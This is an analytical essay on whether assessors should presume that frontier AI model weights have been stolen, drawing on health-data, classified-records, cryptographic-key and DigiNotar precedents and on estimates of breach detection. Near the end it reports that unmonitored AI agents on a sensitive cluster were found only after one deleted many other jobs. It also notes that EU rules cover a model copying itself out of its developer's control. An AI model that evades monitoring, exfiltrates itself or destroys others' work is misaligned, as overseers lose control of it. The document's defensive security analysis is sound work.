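Assessors need a default only when they can't estimate p precisely enough to apply the rule. The evidence may support only a range. If the range runs from 3% to 30% and the threshold is 10%, reasonable assessors will disagree about whether p is above the threshold, and the assessment then uses the default.

One reason to presume compromise in such cases is that a developer can't recall stolen weights or replace them as it would a leaked password. An assessor who presumes compromise needlessly can drop the presumption in the next report, which ends most of the harm it causes. Some of that harm may be permanent, though, such as the loss of a major customer or of a lead over a rival. The argument also weakens as the stolen model becomes outdated.

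Another reason is that the developer holds most of the evidence. It has the access logs, knows where the copies are and can hire people to attack its systems. If an outsider has to prove a breach, the assessor may never see the decisive evidence. Governments are a partial exception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says they have classified intelligence about threats that is unavailable to developers. An intelligence agency might learn before the developer does that a foreign service has the weights.

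A developer that bears the burden of proof also has a reason to collect evidence. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in February 2026, said the company had to gather information from many of its parts to write a report on why it believed it had met its ASL-3 standard. He said this work showed him and his colleagues where the biggest weaknesses were. Afterwards, staff considering changes to the safeguards often pointed out that they would have to justify those changes in the next update.

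Karnofsky worked on that report, and his examples mostly concern filters against misuse. His view of security is more mixed. He thinks the ASL-3 standard led the company to build up its security capacity and limit outgoing data, but he worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from many small, routine improvements. An assessor who asks only about weights could lead other developers to put less effort into such improvements too.

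### Reasons to presume protection

Presuming compromise needlessly can burden a developer heavily if it forces them to meet a very high security standard. Anthropic's leadership thinks its models may reasonably be expected, within two years, to cross thresholds that its earlier policy linked to protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to achieve that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting models to very limited settings. He thinks this would be a bad idea while competitors carried on.

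Situational Awareness argues that strict security is worth the slower research it causes. If every American company accepted a 10% slowdown, the essay says, the country would keep 90% of its progress as an advantage instead of losing all of it to theft. This comparison assumes that China would get everything without the security measures and nothing with them. If theft is less likely, or the measures only partly work, the benefit of slowing down is smaller.

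The better reply to the cost objection is that a presumption doesn't have to trigger a pause. It changes what an assessment assumes about who can run the model, and the assessment's readers can then decide whether a warning, tighter access or a delay is worth its cost. If a law or company policy requires a pause whenever compromise is presumed, the cost of the pause should be included in N, which raises the threshold.

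A developer that has to prove its security may also reveal how to defeat it, since a map of the network or a list of failed tests would be useful to an attacker. Anthropic gives public safety as one reason for redacting its risk reports, but its policy also provides for outside reviewers to see an unredacted or minimally redacted version when the policy requires a review. Evidence can therefore inform an assessment without being made public. Some risk remains because each reviewer with detailed knowledge becomes another possible target for spies. That is a reason to limit who sees the evidence, but not to adopt a default that makes the evidence unnecessary.

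If a presumption applies to every developer, customers and regulators can't use it to tell a careful company from a careless one. If *Closing the AI Security Gap* is right that security at frontier companies is broadly at RAND's SL3, all of them would be presumed exposed to top state operations.

An assessor can still compare companies usefully by applying the presumption of compromise to one class of attacker at a time. One company might show that it can withstand criminal groups while another can't show this, even if both are still presumed exposed to the strongest states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some companies had committed to protecting weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others had made no public commitment.

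### Proving that nothing happened

The most common complaint about presuming compromise is that a developer can't prove its weights haven't been stolen. Logs can contain evidence of a theft, but a clean log doesn't rule one out, because the thief might have avoided leaving a trace.

Anthropic has faced a similar problem with dangerous capabilities. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But those tests don't show that the risk is high either, and a long laboratory trial was inconclusive. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and applied its stricter safeguards anyway. The developer of a well-protected model could likewise be unable to disprove a presumption that its weights have been compromised.

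This objection is most persuasive if the developer must remove all doubt. Under the error-cost rule, the developer only has to bring p below N/(N + M). Even then, the strongest attackers may make the standard very hard to meet. In an exchange on an online forum about AI risk, one participant defined "state-proof" security as an 80 to 90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights over two years, and compared this to RAND's SL5. RAND describes such an operation as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

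Another participant, who reported having worked in formal security, replied that no measures could provide 80% protection for two years against one of the Chinese state's top three priorities. The first participant explained that the definition meant one of the year's top three cyberattacks. The second still thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to protect a file in use against such an attack for two years. The model has to run for customers, so the developer can't just keep its weights offline. The second participant also predicted that no company would accept the isolation and supply-chain controls that RAND considers necessary.

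Neither participant offered measurements, but their positions lead to different results under the rule. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an attacker makes a top-priority effort to steal the weights. If the defence has an 80 to 90% chance of stopping such an effort, the probability of theft is 3 to 6%, below the 10% threshold in the illustrative case. If the sceptic is right and the defence stops only 40% of such efforts, the probability is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%, and the assessor should treat the weights as exposed to that attacker.

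In the second case, the developer fails to meet its burden of proof because its security is too weak, so the result isn't unfair. The result is unfair when a developer has strong security but lacks the records to show it. An assessor can make this less likely by saying in advance what evidence would be enough, so that the developer can start collecting it before the period under review.

### If the weights are already gone

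Some people accept that the weights have probably leaked and conclude that guarding them is pointless. In March 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen compared security at American AI companies to Swiss cheese. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, reports that he called for OpenAI's immediate nationalisation while arguing with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in the company. He then clarified that he didn't want the government to intervene. He was mainly mocking OpenAI's preference for keeping its research closed.

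Situational Awareness quotes a longer version of Andreessen's claim, in which he wrote that he assumed "all such American AI labs are fully penetrated" and that China was downloading their research and code every night. He suggested that spies could bribe cleaners to plug USB sticks into laptops, which is some reason to think a state could steal from the companies but isn't evidence that one had. His claim was also about research and code, not weights. Because he presented it as an assumption, it can be read as a presumption of compromise but not as a report of theft.

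His business partner Ben Horowitz made a similar argument two years later. *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a16z's summary of his interview, calls keeping secrets "a delusion" because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals. The summary cites no theft, and nationality alone is very weak evidence that an employee is a spy. The firm also invests in AI companies and argues for open models in the same summary, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

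A developer still has reason to guard its weights, and not to publish them, even if a theft is likely. If the probability of theft is 20%, there is still an 80% chance that nobody outside has a copy, and publishing would reduce that chance to zero. Even if one state steals the weights, many others still lack a copy. A spy agency has reason to keep its copy to itself, while a published model is available to every criminal group. Guarding the weights also keeps out other states. Situational Awareness warns that weak security would also give the most powerful AI to Russia, Iran and North Korea, whose hackers are capable too.

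The argument also leaves out future models. Someone who copied a model last year doesn't necessarily have this year's, and better security could still protect the next one. The essay adds that China was probably not yet making its most extreme efforts, so companies needed to stay ahead of the spying that was actually happening, not the worst imaginable attack. For the harder case, in which China makes the theft its top priority, the essay relies on an unnamed security expert, who thought that a private crash programme would probably still fail and that only something close to a government project could cut the chance of theft to single digits.

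Andreessen's view is strongest for models that are barely ahead of open ones, because withholding their weights achieves little whether or not someone has stolen them. For more capable models, a likely theft is a reason to give less credit to the filters on the developer's own service, but not a reason to release the weights.

### Whether the presumption rewards better security

A presumption of compromise gives a developer a reason to improve its security only if evidence can overturn the presumption. Suppose the presumption costs a developer 5 units in lost business, while good logs and an outside test cost 2 and have an 80% chance of persuading the assessor. The developer should pay for them, because it expects to save 4 units by spending 2. If no evidence could persuade the assessor, the developer would spend 2 and save nothing. It might still invest in security to protect its business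 from theft, but the presumption would give it no further reason to do so.

A presumption of protection can discourage a developer from looking for breaches, because the assumption is already in its favour and new evidence can only hurt it. Better monitoring might reveal a breach, while patchy logs leave the presumption in place. Under a presumption of compromise, patchy logs count against the developer.

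The size of the penalty also matters. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the company's earlier policy tied required security to a model's capabilities and included a commitment to pause. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure under that policy to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. He found that "ambitious but achievable" targets worked best, and compared this to a runner who goes faster when trying to beat a personal record than a world record.

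Anthropic responded by dropping the broad commitment to pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts this among many commitments the company abandoned. Removing the penalty makes it easier to admit a weakness, but it also removes one reason to fix it. A presumption with moderate consequences, which an outside reviewer can lift, would keep some of that incentive without leaving the decision to the people who would suffer from an unfavourable answer.

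An assessor can also lift the presumption in stages. A developer that can't demonstrate security against top state operations may still be able to show that it withstands criminal groups, and it should get credit for that. The assessor can also lift the presumption for a later model while keeping it for an earlier one. In the hypothetical case with two months of patchy logs, the developer may never recover the missing records, so the presumption could remain for as long as that model is dangerous. But if the developer repairs its logging before it trains the next model, the old gap shouldn't count against the new weights.

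### Intermediate rules

An assessor can use different defaults for different models. One middle option is to require more proof from the developer as models become more capable. This follows from the rule, because a larger M means a lower threshold. The assessor could start by presuming that a weak model's weights are protected, but that the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon are compromised.

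Existing rules scale security duties in this way. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes theft prevention under the European AI Act and its code of practice as a continuing duty that depends on risk. Providers must choose protections in proportion to foreseeable threats and keep testing them until they publish or securely delete the model. The code also covers the possibility that a model copies itself out of the developer's control.

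This approach can act too late. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises to strengthen the security of its weights "if and when" it observes that its models are proficient at certain dangerous tasks. By then, someone may already have copied a model whose abilities the developer hadn't yet tested. The burden should therefore depend on what a model is likely to be able to do, not only on what tests have confirmed. OpenAI's framework comes closer to this by requiring extra safeguards during development for models forecast to reach its Critical level.

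*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a stronger default security standard for internal models that are riskier than the company's best public one, such as versions without safeguards and versions that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. The minimum would be roughly the security needed against the fourth of RAND's five classes of attacker, which includes leading state-sponsored groups. To apply the standard, a company would need a full inventory of its internal models and a way to decide which ones need closer testing. The stronger default suits an assessor because a research copy without safeguards can have a much larger M than the public version of the same model.

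The other middle option is to let the burden of proof shift. The assessor starts by presuming that the weights have been compromised, and the developer has to produce initial evidence that they are secure, such as complete access records and an outside test against a named attacker. If this evidence is good enough, anyone who still suspects a theft must point to something specific, such as an unexplained transfer or a storage site that the test left out, and the developer has to answer it.

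This spares the developer from ruling out every imaginable theft, and it doesn't require outsiders to find evidence that only the developer has. In the hypothetical case, full records and a successful outside test might shift the burden of proof for four of the six months. For the other two, the developer would still have to replace the missing logs with other evidence, perhaps the cloud provider's record of outgoing traffic.

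Under the error-cost rule, the initial evidence should at least be strong enough to bring p below the threshold for the model and attacker being assessed. With M = 9 and N = 1, that threshold is 10%. For a more dangerous model with M = 99 and the same N, it is 1%.

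## Rules in other fields that presume compromise

Several rules already put the burden of proof on whoever holds the evidence. When a hospital posts a patient's records to the wrong address, or an archive loses a box of secret documents, nobody may know whether an outsider has read them. American rules for health data, classified documents and cryptographic keys set out what the organisation should do next. They differ in what triggers them, who has to rebut the suspicion of compromise, what evidence counts and what happens if the evidence is insufficient.

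### Health records in the wrong hands

American hospitals and health insurers must notify patients after a breach of their health information. If the breach happens at a firm that handles data for them, that firm must notify the hospital or insurer. eCFR's *§ 164.402 Definitions*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations, requires all of these organisations to presume a breach whenever someone obtains, uses or discloses the information in a way that the privacy rules don't permit. To rebut the presumption, the organisation must demonstrate "a low probability that the protected health information has been compromised". eCFR's *§ 164.414 Administrative requirements and burden of proof* places the burden of proof on the organisation.

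The rule has three narrow exceptions. One covers recipients who couldn't reasonably have kept the information. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which wrote the rule, illustrated this exception in the Federal Register (2013) with a batch of insurance statements sent to the wrong people. If the post office returns some envelopes unopened, the sender can conclude nobody read those. It should treat the rest as potential breaches, even though it has no evidence that anyone opened them.

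Outside the exceptions, the organisation must consider at least four factors in a risk assessment. Each has a rough counterpart for model weights.

| Factor | Example from HHS | Closest question about weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nature and extent of the information | Names and addresses identify patients at once; discharge dates and diagnoses may not | How capable is the model, and are the files complete enough to run? |
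| Who used or received it | Another organisation bound by the privacy rules is a safer recipient than an employer who can work out which employee a record describes | Was it a contractor, a criminal group or a state? |
| Whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it | Forensic analysis of a stolen and recovered laptop shows that nobody opened the files | Did the weights leave the network, or did an intruder only have the chance to take them? |
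| How far the organisation has reduced the risk | A trustworthy recipient confirms having destroyed the information | Can anyone confirm that no copy survives? |

The organisation has to weigh the factors together. For instance, a promise to destroy a document counts for more from another hospital than from a stranger. HHS expects the assessment to be thorough and its conclusions reasonable, but it doesn't say what percentage counts as a "low probability". Two careful hospitals could therefore both put the probability at 10% and disagree about whether that is low.

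If the assessment doesn't demonstrate a low probability of compromise, the hospital or insurer must notify the patients and HHS, and in some cases the media. HHS lists breaches that affect more than 500 people on its website. An organisation can also skip the assessment and send the required notices. Notification can be embarrassing and expensive, but the hospital can stay open while it gathers evidence, and a presumption that weights are compromised needn't halt AI development either.

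The duty to notify covers only "unsecured" information. If the organisation has encrypted or destroyed the data by methods that HHS specifies, it doesn't have to notify anyone. A developer could similarly argue that a thief who took only an encrypted copy of the weights, without the key, can't run the model. That argument would not apply to a theft from the servers that run the model, where the weights have to be decrypted for use.

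### Why HHS changed the test

HHS adopted the presumption in 2013 to replace a test it had introduced four years earlier. Under the old test, recorded in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 164.402 Definitions* (2010), a violation counted as a breach only if it posed "a significant risk of financial, reputational, or other harm" to the patient. HHS had chosen that test to match many state laws and to keep patients from getting so many trivial notices that they stopped reading them.

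About 70 public comments addressed this test, according to the Federal Register. About 60 supported it. Most of these came from healthcare providers, insurers and professional associations, and some came from members of Congress. Supporters argued that the organisation that lost the data knew most about the incident and could best judge its likely effects. About ten comments, from consumer groups and other members of Congress, opposed the test. Some opponents wanted patients to hear about every violation and judge the risk themselves. Others accepted that trivial incidents needed no notice but wanted organisations to assess whether someone had compromised the information, not whether the patient would suffer harm.

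HHS largely took this last view, though most of the comments had favoured the old test. It gave two main reasons:

- **The default was unclear.** Some commenters couldn't tell whether an organisation had to notify patients unless it ruled out a significant risk, or only if someone demonstrated one. HHS thought that some people had read the test as setting a much higher bar for notification than it intended.
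- **Harm was too subjective.** HHS agreed that different organisations would judge harm to a patient differently and reach inconsistent results.

The first reason applies directly to risk assessments for AI models. The companion provision already put the burden of proof on the organisation, but readers still disagreed about what to do when the evidence was inconclusive. A framework that requires the developer to demonstrate security can leave the same doubt unless it also specifies what the assessor should assume if the developer cannot do so.

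The second reason carries over less well. Suppose a thief has a 40% chance of having read a list that could cause patients only minor embarrassment. A hospital might have stayed silent under the old test, but it would struggle to call 40% a low probability under the new one. Requiring notice in such a case may be sensible when the response is always a letter and patients know better than the hospital what would hurt them. But the harm from stolen weights could range from almost nothing to a catastrophe, and setting the threshold under the error-cost rule requires an estimate of that harm. Even HHS did not drop harm entirely, since its first factor includes how sensitive the information is.

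HHS also refused to require notification after every violation. It gave the example of a doctor's office that receives another patient's fax by mistake, calls the sender and destroys the fax. Notifying the patient would worry them for no good reason, and sending many such notices would be expensive. HHS in effect judged that the harms of needless presumptions add up, so it lets the organisation rebut the presumption.

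### Classified documents that nobody can find

Archives sometimes lose track of classified records without any sign of theft. *Classified Records Said to be Missing from National Archives* (Aftergood, 2012) reported that a three-year investigation had found that 81 boxes of Top Secret or nuclear weapons information were missing from a federal records centre near Washington. Staff also couldn't locate another 1,540 boxes of less sensitive classified material. An official said there were no indications of theft or espionage, but that didn't establish whether the boxes had been misfiled, destroyed without a record or stolen.

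American rules require people to act on this kind of uncertainty. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2001.48*, anyone who knows that classified information "has been or may have been" lost or disclosed must report it immediately. Under the White House science office's version, eCFR's *§ 2400.33 Loss or possible compromise*, the security officer must then act as soon as possible, without waiting for proof that an outsider saw anything. The officer opens an inquiry and alerts the agency that produced the information so that it can assess and limit the damage. Similarly, an assessor who presumes that weights are exposed works out what a thief could do with the model before anyone has confirmed a theft.

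Private companies that hold government secrets follow the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements* (2024). When a company receives a report of a security violation involving classified information, it must immediately start a preliminary inquiry. If the inquiry confirms a "loss, compromise, or suspected compromise", the company must promptly report it to the government agency that supervises its security, even without proof that a spy read the document. Its final report must give specific reasons for concluding that a loss, compromise or suspected compromise did or didn't occur.

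These three rules have some of the effects of a presumption of compromise, although they lack the explicit default that HHS adopted. Suspicion alone is enough to require a report, and a company that finds no compromise has to justify that conclusion. But none of the rules states that an organisation must presume missing material compromised until it shows otherwise. The contractors' rule uses the term "presumed loss" without explaining when a company has to presume one.

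Some agencies' rules come closer to a formal finding that compromise can't be ruled out. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service requires a preliminary report within 24 hours of a possible compromise and allows three findings after an inquiry. One covers cases in which the probability of damage "cannot be discounted", but this refers to damage, not to whether anyone obtained the information. STIG Viewer's *Security Incident/Spillage* (2026), which reproduces a US Defense Department checklist, encourages staff to resolve an incident early and at a low level if they have ruled out compromise and national security hasn't been harmed. If they can't rule out compromise, they don't have this option, but they must hold an inquiry or investigation in both cases.

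The rules also differ on who investigates. An older U.S. Army regulation, *AR 380-5 Chapter VI Compromise of Classified Information*, called for a "disinterested" investigator, meaning one with no stake in the result. A defense contractor starts by investigating itself, but after certain cyber incidents the Defense Department can ask for access to the contractor's equipment to determine whether an intruder took the department's information. An AI developer that reports on its own weights usually faces no comparable check.

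### Cryptographic keys

Cryptographic keys are secret values that lock and unlock encrypted messages. The military and intelligence agencies have particularly strict rules for handling them, because the theft of a key may go unnoticed. The *COMSEC Access Briefing* (2021) from DCSA, the US agency that oversees contractors' security, warns that a weakness at any point could compromise everything the system protects and that the loss "may never be detected". Staff therefore have to follow set procedures for each key from creation to disposal.

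These procedures let people report a problem before anyone notices a theft. The US Air Force's *Reporting COMSEC Deviations* (2000) includes sample reports for incidents involving lost equipment, unreliable people, faulty encryption and a "practice dangerous to security". Investigators then evaluate the incident. *COMSEC insecurity*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an insecurity as an incident that investigators have determined to "jeopardize" the security of keys or messages. The definition doesn't require them to show that an enemy has a copy of the key.

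This is a lower standard than proof of theft, but it puts the burden of proof on the key's custodian less clearly than the health rule puts it on a hospital. The custodian can also usually replace a suspect key without first determining what happened, so there is less reason to argue about who has to prove what.

### DigiNotar and the Dutch government's certificates

The Dutch government faced a similar choice with much more at stake. When someone visits a secure website, the browser checks the site's certificate, a digital document that shows the site is genuine. Companies called certificate authorities sign certificates with their secret keys. One of them, DigiNotar, issued certificates for ordinary websites and for the Dutch state's online services.

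An intruder broke into DigiNotar's network in June 2011 and began creating false certificates in July. DigiNotar noticed later that month and revoked the false certificates it found, but it didn't tell the public. It later said an outside security audit had concluded that it had revoked them all. In late August, an internet user in Iran found a false certificate for Google that still worked. Someone had used it to intercept the traffic of Iranian Gmail users.

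At first, the Dutch government kept trusting the certificates for its own services, which DigiNotar issued separately. The security company Fox-IT then found traces of the intruder on the systems that issued them. It found no proof that the intruder had made false government certificates but couldn't rule this out, partly because DigiNotar kept relevant logs on servers that the intruder had controlled. On 3 September, the government withdrew its trust in all of DigiNotar's certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt later that month.

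No standing rule required the government to presume compromise. It stopped trusting DigiNotar after a confirmed break-in, in effect because nobody could show that the government branch was uncompromised. The decision was disruptive because public bodies needed time to install replacement certificates. At the government's request, Microsoft delayed an update in the Netherlands that would have blocked the old ones. The government could accept this disruption because other authorities could supply new certificates, and because continued trust might have let an intruder impersonate the state.

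DigiNotar had passed audits before the attack, and the accounting firm PwC had certified it against ETSI TS 101 456, a European standard that sets policy and management requirements for authorities issuing certificates for electronic signatures. Fox-IT nevertheless found a weak administrator password, outdated software on public web servers and no antivirus protection on the servers it examined. All the certificate servers belonged to one Windows domain, so an attacker could access all of them with one stolen login. The certification was therefore poor evidence that DigiNotar could withstand this intruder.

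### "Assume breach" in zero-trust design

Security engineers often say that they "assume breach", which sounds like a presumption of compromise. The phrase belongs to zero trust, an approach to network design in which users and devices aren't trusted just because they are inside the organisation's network. The system checks each request and grants only as much access as the task requires. NIST's 2020 guide, *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207), advises engineers to design as though an attacker were already present.

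Zero trust is advice about how to build systems, not a finding that a breach has occurred. Engineers follow it whether or not there has been a breach, and no evidence of good security would lead them to drop it. A hospital could run a zero-trust network for years without ever having to presume that its patients' records had been breached.

An assessor should therefore not treat a developer's statement that it assumes breach as an admission that someone has its weights. The developer usually assumes that an intruder has reached some part of its network, and designs the network to keep that intruder away from the parts that matter. The statement alone is not evidence either way, but good evidence that the design works, such as a test in which an attacker starts inside the network and fails to reach the weights, would count in favour of protection.

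### Where the comparison fails

The owner of a cryptographic key can replace it, which makes a stolen copy useless for future messages, but a developer can't do that to stolen weights. In April 2001, an American EP-3E surveillance plane landed on the Chinese island of Hainan after colliding with a Chinese fighter. According to the *10th Anniversary Edition EP 3 Damage Assessment*, the United States replaced all the plane's keys within 15 hours, except one used worldwide for GPS. It had no comparable procedure for the intelligence material on board. Planners had assumed that crews would protect or destroy such material before losing it, but emergency destruction methods hadn't kept up with a shift from hardware to software.

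Model weights are more like that intelligence material. Replacing a key protects new messages, though a thief may still be able to read those recorded earlier. If a developer withdraws a model and trains another, the thief's copy of the old one still works. Correctly presuming compromise therefore prevents most of the future harm from a lost key and perhaps only a little of the harm from stolen weights.

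Health records are closer to weights, because a hospital can't take back a diagnosis once a stranger has seen it. A breach notice still gives patients a chance to protect themselves, for example by watching for fraud. Presuming that weights are exposed could give software companies and health agencies the same chance.

The larger difference is that all these rules need a triggering event. The hospital rule applies only after a hospital discloses records improperly, and the archive rule only when an archive has reason to think that documents are missing. The Dutch government acted after a break-in. A general presumption of compromise would apply to weights from the day a developer trained them, even with no sign of trouble. The equivalent for hospitals would be a duty to keep proving that nobody had ever copied their files. HHS declined to require notices after every known violation, so its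 rule is a precedent for shifting the burden once something has gone wrong, but not for presuming compromise from the start.

Supporters of a general presumption can reply that triggers work badly for weights. People who receive someone else's medical letter may tell the hospital, and an inventory can reveal a missing box. But a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place and has no reason to report the theft. A presumption that applied only after a visible incident would therefore mostly cover thefts by careless thieves.

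The rules for cryptographic keys suggest a middle course, because a lapse in handling can count as an incident before anyone detects a loss. An assessor could treat a gap in the custody of weights the same way. In the hypothetical case, the assessor would presume compromise for the two months of patchy logs but not for the four months with full records. That would reward complete records, but it would also give the developer an incentive to hide gaps, and a skilled state thief might leave the logs looking complete. The assessor would need a reason other than a gap in the records to presume exposure to that attacker.

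## What the absence of a detected breach shows

A developer with complete records and a developer with almost none can both truthfully write, "We have no evidence of a breach." Either may have had no alarm, outside tip, ransom demand or sighting of a copy. How much an assessor can conclude from the statement depends on how likely someone was to notice a theft.

### From silence to a probability

The *detection probability*, d, is the chance that a theft would have been discovered by now if it had happened. Suppose thieves have copied the weights of 200 out of 1,000 developers, so each developer starts with a 20% chance of being a victim. If d is 30%, 60 of the 200 victims know about the theft and 140 don't. Those 140 and the 800 developers that had no theft make up the 940 with no evidence of a breach. Of these 940, 140, or 14.9%, have had their weights stolen. Finding no evidence of a breach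 therefore lowers a developer's estimated chance of being a victim only from 20% to about 15%.

If d is 90%, only 20 victims remain unaware. They are among 820 silent developers, so the probability of theft falls to 2.4%.

In general, let p be the probability of theft before the assessor considers the silence. Then:

probability of theft given silence = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p))

The fraction's numerator is the probability of an undetected theft, and its denominator is that probability plus the probability that no theft took place.

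| d (illustrative) | Starting from p = 5% | Starting from p = 20% | Starting from p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 3.6% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The formula leaves out false alarms. If a fifth of the 800 untouched developers had an alarm they couldn't explain, only 640 would be silent, and the 2.4% would rise to 3.0%.

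Under the error-cost rule, an assessor who starts with a 20% probability of compromise and has a threshold of 10% can treat the weights as protected solely because no breach has been detected only if d is above about 56%. With a threshold of 1%, d has to be above 96%. The developer therefore has to support a figure for d, and "We have no evidence of a breach" doesn't support one. This is true under either default, because the choice of default doesn't change how strong the evidence from not detecting a breach is.

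The assessor also has to avoid counting the lack of an alarm twice. In the hypothetical case with patchy logs, the 20% estimate already reflected all the evidence, including that lack, so the assessor shouldn't put it through the formula again.

Using a single value of d for every attacker can also mislead. Suppose the 20% consists of a 10% chance that a criminal group stole the weights and a 10% chance that a foreign intelligence service did. The criminals would probably try to sell their copy, so d is 90% for them but only 10% for the intelligence service. If no theft has been detected, the probability that the criminals stole the weights falls to 1.1%, while the probability for the intelligence service stays at 10%. The total falls to 11.1%, and nearly all of it now comes from the intelligence service, whose theft is harder to detect.

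### What sets the detection probability

Logs help only if they cover every place that holds the weights. Full logs of the public service, for example, won't reveal a theft from a research cluster. A thief may also be able to bypass the logs on a well-monitored machine. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a yearly review by Google's incident-response business, describes intruders who copy virtual disks straight from the storage system to get databases of user accounts, without logging in to the machine that uses the disks. If intruders copied a developer's weights this way, the machine's own access log might show nothing unusual.

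Logs also expire. Mandiant treats 90 days as the standard period for keeping them, but intruders who used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed for an average of 393 days. With 90 days of logs, an investigator of an average intrusion couldn't see how the intruders got in or what they took in the first ten months. In *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the same findings, Kutscher (2026) adds that BRICKSTORM leaves few traces because it runs on network appliances with little storage and no room for the usual security tools. Some intruders also wipe logs and falsify file dates. A developer can make this harder by sending its logs to a central store immediately and setting an alarm for when they stop arriving.

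Measuring outgoing data is especially useful for weights because the files are so large. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a thief sending out 10 megabytes a second needs a little over two days, and the sudden increase in traffic may set off an alarm. At a hundredth of that speed, the theft takes about 230 days and may be hard to distinguish from ordinary traffic. To detect it, the developer would have to add up outgoing data over many months as well as watch for bursts, and a 90-day log would show less than two fifths of the transfer.

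If a cloud company runs the hardware, it holds some of the evidence of any breach. The assessor should ask whether the host must tell the developer about an intrusion, how quickly, and whether the developer can see the host's logs. If the host has no duty to report, its silence is weak evidence that no breach occurred. The host's staff may also be among the suspects, and its logs are weak evidence about its own insiders. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on an online forum, argues that the corporate spies Anthropic promised to withstand would include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also offer its models on their clouds. This argument concerns the scope of Anthropic's promise and is not evidence that any of the three has stolen anything.

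Detection also depends on what the thief does with the copy, since leakers and extortionists reveal the theft while spies keep it secret. Intruders can also be discovered through the damage they do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how Anthropic discovered a group of unmonitored AI agents on a sensitive cluster only because one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Weight theft would not be discovered this way, because copying weights does no such damage.

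A developer can combine these factors into a rough estimate. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a thief would take the weights from a place with logs, a 70% chance that the logs still exist, and a 60% chance that staff would recognise the theft in them. The chance of discovery through logs is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%. If there is also an independent 10% chance that the copy would surface in public, the chance of discovery by either route, d, is about 40%. Even if staff recognised every theft in the surviving logs, the chance of discovery through logs would be only 56%, because the other 44% of thefts would have no surviving logs to examine.

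These estimates have to apply to successful thefts. A monitoring system might catch 95% of all attempts but a much smaller share of those that get past every other defence, since the skills needed to get past access controls also help an attacker avoid alarms. A detection rate from tests against mediocre attackers will therefore be too high for attackers capable of stealing the weights.

### How long intruders stay unnoticed

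No theft of model weights has been publicly confirmed, so the closest measurements of how long one could go unnoticed come from ordinary break-ins. In the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had got themselves hired as remote IT workers. These cases are a better guide to a quiet theft of weights because both kinds of intruder try to keep their access for a long time.

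The victim found the first evidence in 52% of cases. An outside organisation told the victim in 34%, and the attacker did in the remaining 14%. Excluding the cases in which the attacker told the victim, outside organisations did so about 40% of the time. In ransomware cases, attackers announced themselves 44% of the time because they wanted to be paid. A thief who only wants to use a model has no reason to announce the theft.

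Because of the delay in detection, the absence of a detected breach in recent months is especially weak evidence that none occurred. Anthropic published its August report 30 days after the end of the period it covered. If a spy had broken in during the last week of that period and stayed hidden for the typical 122 days, the company would have published the report before anyone noticed. If no breach from that period has been found a year later, an assessor can give that more weight, provided the developer has kept the logs and rechecked them.

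Developers also differ in what they count as evidence of a breach. Some criminals specialise in gaining initial access, often through a fake browser update or a malicious advertisement, and then pass that access to a second group. According to Kutscher, the median time before the second group had access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A developer that routinely closes small malware alerts as harmless might therefore report no evidence of a breach even though it had seen the start of one.

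Mandiant can count only the intrusions that somebody found. Suppose there were 100 intrusions and nobody discovered 40 of them. If the other 60 matched the published figures, victims would have found about 31 themselves, and only 30 of the 100 would have been discovered within 14 days. The published figures would still be 52% and 14 days. Neither figure is an estimate of d, and an assessor who reads the 52% as "victims notice about half of all intrusions" will be too optimistic.

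Exercises avoid this problem because the testers know that an intrusion took place. In 2023, CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, broke into another federal agency without warning its defenders, partly through an unpatched web server. The intrusion went unnoticed for about five months. In 2022, CISA's testers entered the network of a large infrastructure operator whose security CISA considered mature. The operator's staff didn't detect the testers, even when the testers deliberately did things that should have provoked a response.

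Two exercises can't establish a typical detection rate, and CISA has reason to publish the ones that other organisations can learn from. Neither target was an AI company. But both organisations could have said throughout the exercises that they had no evidence of a breach.

### Access that Anthropic did not notice

Anthropic learned of the contractors' access to Mythos Preview only from an outside tip, in April 2026. The contractors had got their API key through a flaw in a data-collection platform. The Next Web reports that this route had been open for several weeks, and that Anthropic cut it off within 90 minutes of the tip. That response was fast, but it does not show how likely Anthropic is to notice such access on its own.

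This may be the event described in Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release and had used it regularly since. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. They located the model using details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting start-up. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no indication that the activity had spread further.

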